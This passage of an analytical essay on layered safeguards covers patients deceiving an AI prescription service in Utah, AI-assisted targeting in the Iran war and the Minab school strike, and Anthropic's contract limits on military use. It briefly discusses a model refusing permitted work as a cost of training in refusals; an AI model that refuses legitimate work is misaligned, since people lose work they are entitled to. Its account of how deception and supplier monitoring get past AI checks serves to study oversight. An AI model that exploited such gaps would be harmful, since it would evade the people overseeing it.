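The record also comes from a particular version of the AI. Doctronic plans to update its guidelines regularly and wants to use clinical outcomes in training. After a substantial change, the earlier cases are weaker evidence about the new version, so it would be reasonable to return to full review for a while.

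### Patients who set out to deceive

The arithmetic assumes that future patients resemble the early ones, but people who lie to get a medicine break this assumption. If one patient in 1,000 lies, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 include no liars, and the record then contains no information about how the AI handles them. A person whose false story works can use it again and share it with others. The error rate for that story might be close to 100%, while the rate among honest patients stays at 0.6%.

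The reviewing doctor may not notice a lie either, because the doctor sees the same answers and photographs as the AI. Both layers then fail, however skilled the doctor is. In Nolla's pilot, patients are probably most likely to lie about their age. The service is for adults, acne is common among teenagers, and a photograph of a face can't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

Information that doesn't come from the patient is a better defence. Doctronic must verify each patient's identity through an outside company and check the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should also require access to the patient's health record, and compares this with the information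 clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. Nolla's AI has less to check against because a first prescription has no earlier one to compare it with.

To measure how well the systems handle deception, the state would have to test them, for instance by paying people to pose as patients with false histories and counting how many get a prescription. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic continually runs adversarial tests. The company's agreement with Utah requires monthly figures on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't list the results of those tests among them.

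## Military targeting: contract limits and human approval of strikes

The EU AI Act doesn't cover military systems, so human review of a strike planned with AI depends mostly on the armed force's own procedures. The AI provider can add limits in its contract. Most of the safeguards in the earlier cases are of little use here, because the provider already knows who the customer is and a defence ministry can negotiate for a model with fewer restrictions instead of using a jailbreak. In the last two days of February 2026, the US government broke with Anthropic over contract limits, and a US missile hit a girls' primary school in the first hours of a war on Iran.

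### What Maven does

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets, according to *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute analysis by a US Air Force officer. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that it helps choose the weapons. During the Iran war, Anthropic's Claude worked inside Maven as an extra "reasoning layer". The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't create targets directly but helps identify points of interest. Military staff review Maven's proposals before a commander approves a strike.

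Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days now take seconds. The speed also protects American crews. Another US commander said that warnings of Iranian threats now reach the cockpit in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That is an average of about one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because the number of reviewers isn't public. Fifty teams working in parallel, for example, could each have spent 72 minutes per target. Much of the review also took place before the war. Kaine (2026), a US senator, describes the first strikes as drawn from preselected lists of verified targets.

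Staff probably had less time for targets they added during the fighting. The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow.

### What "appropriate" human judgment means

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every use of force. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It then sorts weapons by who selects the target:

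| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Special approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, though software may find and rank candidates | Not required |
| Autonomous, supervised by an operator, for defence against incoming attacks | The weapon | Not required if it targets only equipment |
| Most other autonomous weapons | The weapon | Required before development and again before use |

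The deputy secretary of defense can waive the special approval in cases of urgent military need.

A cruise missile aimed at a building that people have chosen is at most semi-autonomous. Maven probably falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems, because it proposes targets but doesn't fire at them. The Pentagon's general principles for AI still apply to it. But software that influences thousands of strikes could go into service without the special approval that a new type of autonomous drone would need.

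The directive's glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguous wording from the 2012 version. According to CNAS (2023), a think tank, the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

Some flexibility is reasonable because a ship's crew under missile attack may have no time to approve each interception, while people planning a strike on a fixed building may have weeks. But a phrase that covers both cases gives an inspector very little to measure. The directive requires operator training and understandable displays. It doesn't set a minimum decision time or a share of planted errors that operators must catch.

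### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, three missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, in rapid succession. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts run as high as 182, the figure reported by Iranian state media. The military had believed the building belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

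Press reports citing US officials give three causes: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The evidence for them isn't equally strong.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. According to the New York Times, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had already pointed to it in March, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the investigators also found old satellite images. Kaine's letter cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the building's status as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating it as a target.

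The account of the ignored warnings is specific but rests on anonymous sources. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen writes that databases flagged intelligence on potential targets as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the military's target development software. If this is right, an automated safeguard worked and people overrode it, which is the reverse of automation bias.

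The role of AI is the least clear. According to Outlook India, the investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision. GZERO Media cautions that people now tend to blame AI even without evidence that anyone used it.

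Most of these statements can be true together. Software can work as designed and still rank a false record highly. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI "can speed up that type of error".

Militaries made terrible mistakes before they had AI. In 1988 an overwhelmed crew on the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. AI is better judged by whether it reduces such errors, and so far there is little sign that it does. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced early targeting AI in Somalia. This doesn't prove that the AI caused the rise, since the campaign itself may have changed.

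### How one stale record passes four checks

A target normally has to pass several checks before a strike, but one wrong database entry can cause all of them to fail.

The first check is whether the information about a target is current. Revalidation should reveal when a building has changed use, but only if somebody looks at new evidence. An analyst who confirms only that the building is still listed as a naval base has not checked whether it is still used as one. Each such confirmation also gives the record a more recent date, which can make it look more reliable than it is.

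The next check is the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. It protects a school only if someone has recorded the building as a school, with the right coordinates. If the target list and the no-strike list both use the same agency's data, one mistake can put a building on the first and keep it off the second.

A military lawyer then considers whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If the file describes a naval base and no civilians, the lawyer will conclude that the target is lawful and the expected harm isn't excessive, and the reasoning may be faultless. But the law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows the military didn't take them all. A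 lawyer who asked for the date of the latest image would be applying that rule, because the description alone wouldn't show that the intelligence was outdated.

Finally, the commander receives a target that analysts have revalidated, that is on no protected list and that a lawyer has cleared. All three checks may rely on the same old observation, even though they appear independent.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are really civilian buildings with outdated records. If three checks each caught half of them independently, one or two would remain. If all three relied on the outdated records, an extreme form of correlated failure, all 10 would remain. A single check against new satellite images would leave two if it caught 80% of the errors.

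Independent information about the Minab target did exist. It included the analyst's doubt from 2019 and publicly available data that, Kaine writes, clearly showed a school. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked the target with Israel's military, which was fighting the same war. Israel might have had the same outdated information, though.

The warnings were the most useful of these because they reached the people preparing the strikes. A stronger design would take any target with an old record off the list until an analyst had looked at recent evidence, and a commander who wanted an exception would have to sign for that one target. If 300 of 1,000 targets had warnings and each took two hours to recheck, 50 analysts working 12-hour shifts could finish in a day. With lists drawn up before the war, the planners could probably have spared a day.

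### The missing review after the strike

Lewis considers checks after a strike even more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision, because a military that doesn't assess the effects can't learn from its mistakes. The US procedure for these checks has three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

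Cohen reports that within a week the military finished the first two stages, which indicated US responsibility. By early July nobody had ordered the third, and sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A separate inquiry had interviewed the service members involved, but CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the results. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the failures went back years and needed longer study.

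That may justify a delay in assigning blame, but not withholding practical lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets. They could have been told that old records needed to be rechecked before anyone established who was at fault.

The inquiry's findings went to CENTCOM in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that senators demanded their release in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, reported that the document was nearly finished but would not be released until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon had not published it by 26 November. President Trump has said he doubts that any report can be conclusive. According to EconoTimes, a United Nations mission has cited grounds to believe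 that the strike was a war crime.

Until the findings are public, outsiders can't determine whether the strike would have happened without Maven. They would need to know who put the school on the list for the first day, what the software displayed about the record's age, and who dismissed the warning.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under terms that barred two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, and on 27 February, the day before the war, Trump ordered the government to stop using its products. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Trump also told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for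 suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Neither limit would have protected the school. A person makes the final decision when Maven is used, so it isn't a fully autonomous weapon, and the surveillance clause is about surveillance of Americans. The limits address deliberate choices about how to use AI, but published accounts describe the strike as a mistake made in a permitted use.

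Unlike a classifier, a contract limit doesn't stop misuse by itself. It works only if the customer obeys it, or if the supplier notices a breach and responds. Amodei's statement suggests that Anthropic could do little to notice breaches and respond to them. A company that doesn't know whether its model was used in one of the most heavily reported strikes of the war would have trouble detecting a forbidden use that the military wanted to hide. As with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the people best placed to find misuse work for the customer.

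A supplier can support a contract limit by training the model to refuse the forbidden work. This safeguard operates even when nobody is monitoring the model, but it reintroduces false alarms, where the model refuses permitted work, and a refusal during a battle could get people killed.

### Whether a supplier should be a layer at all

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government, not Anthropic's unelected executives, should decide how the military uses force. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can review what the government does. If each supplier could set its own conditions on the use of force, military policy would depend on which company had won a contract.

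There is also the practical objection that commanders have to know a system will work when they need it. If crews depend on AI to warn them within two or three seconds, a supplier that withdraws its model during a dispute could endanger them. The Pentagon can add that laws and Directive 3000.09 already restrain it.

Anthropic replies that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. The company that builds a model may well know more about how it fails than the buyer does, and manufacturers of other products routinely refuse to approve unsafe uses. On surveillance, Anthropic argues that the law hasn't kept up with AI. Government agencies can legally buy data about people's movements and web browsing, and AI makes it practical to combine this data into profiles of millions of people. A promise to act lawfully offers limited protection if the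 law permits such profiling.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a limited safeguard. It allows these weapons once senior officials approve them, and the Pentagon can waive that approval or rewrite the policy. A restriction that the Pentagon can lift alone offers less protection than one that needs someone else's consent. A supplier's main contribution is judgment that doesn't depend on the chain of command, so it may object to a policy that everyone inside the Pentagon has accepted.

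Anthropic's argument supports its right to refuse a sale, but not a right to make the government buy on its terms. The Pentagon could have chosen another supplier. It can argue that switching wasn't enough, because contractors who build Claude into their own products would bring Anthropic's limits back into military systems, but it could have excluded Claude from just those products. With the supply-chain label, the Pentagon went much further and treated a disagreement over terms as a threat of sabotage. Other suppliers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic when it refused, which makes contract limits a weaker safeguard even for companies that still have them.

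Competition also weakens contract limits. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* describes a court brief, reported in June, in which the US government said the military was using xAI's Grok model in Maven against Iran. When another model can do the work, one company's refusal delays the customer and perhaps leaves it with a somewhat worse model, much as a hacker banned from one chatbot can move to another. A limit shared by all the leading suppliers would be far harder to avoid, but it would also give a few companies a joint veto over defence policy, which would make the Pentagon's objection much stronger.

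Congress could settle the question of legitimacy by writing the two limits into law. The limits would then apply to any model the Pentagon bought, and no company would have to risk its business to defend them. Someone with access to classified systems would still have to check that the military complied, since a supplier may not know when its model has helped to choose a target.
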